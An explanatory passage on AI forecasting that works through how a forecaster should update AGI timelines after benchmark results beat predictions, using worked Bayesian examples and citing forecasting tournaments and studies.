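A forecaster who badly underestimates a benchmark may still keep the same AGI date. Whether this is reasonable depends on how closely they thought the two were connected. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to fast benchmark progress, under which a certain score has a 50% chance, and 90% to slow progress, under which it has a 5% chance. The score then has a 9.5% chance overall, close to the average that superforecasters gave the four AI results in 2022. If AI achieves it, the probability of fast progress rises from 10% to 53%. The AGI forecast should then change by:

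43 points × (chance of AGI if benchmarks rise fast − chance if they rise slowly)

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2050 a 60% chance in the fast case and 15% in the slow case should raise the forecast by 19 points. One who gives 22% and 17% should raise it by only two. The forecast should stay the same only if the two chances are equal, which would mean that benchmark progress is no evidence about when AGI will arrive.

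Before the results came in, one team in the 2022 tournament wrote that AI in particular domains was advancing much faster than many experts had predicted, but that this was "not the same as AGI". In its study of 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI found a similar view among some people with long timelines. People who held this view beforehand can keep their AGI dates without being evasive, but they still have to record that their benchmark forecasts were wrong.

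Forecasters who give the same reply are shielding their belief from evidence if they previously cited low scores as a reason to expect AGI late. The same is true if they would have counted a stalled benchmark in their favor, because a fast rise must then count against them. Someone who chose the slow scenario in 2025 because they expected people to still make the breakthroughs can't now dismiss the Riemann proof as irrelevant. They could fairly answer that Alpöge guided the work, and say what AI would have to do alone to change their mind.

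Forecasters in 2021 had less reason to distrust their slower forecasts than they do now. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Since then, they have mostly erred by expecting slower progress, and a forecaster who has made that error on several different measures should suspect a common cause.

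Such a fault will not show up quickly in long-range AGI forecasts. If Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030, the result will favour the AI experts' 9% over the superforecasters' 1% by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and recording each type of forecaster's accuracy.
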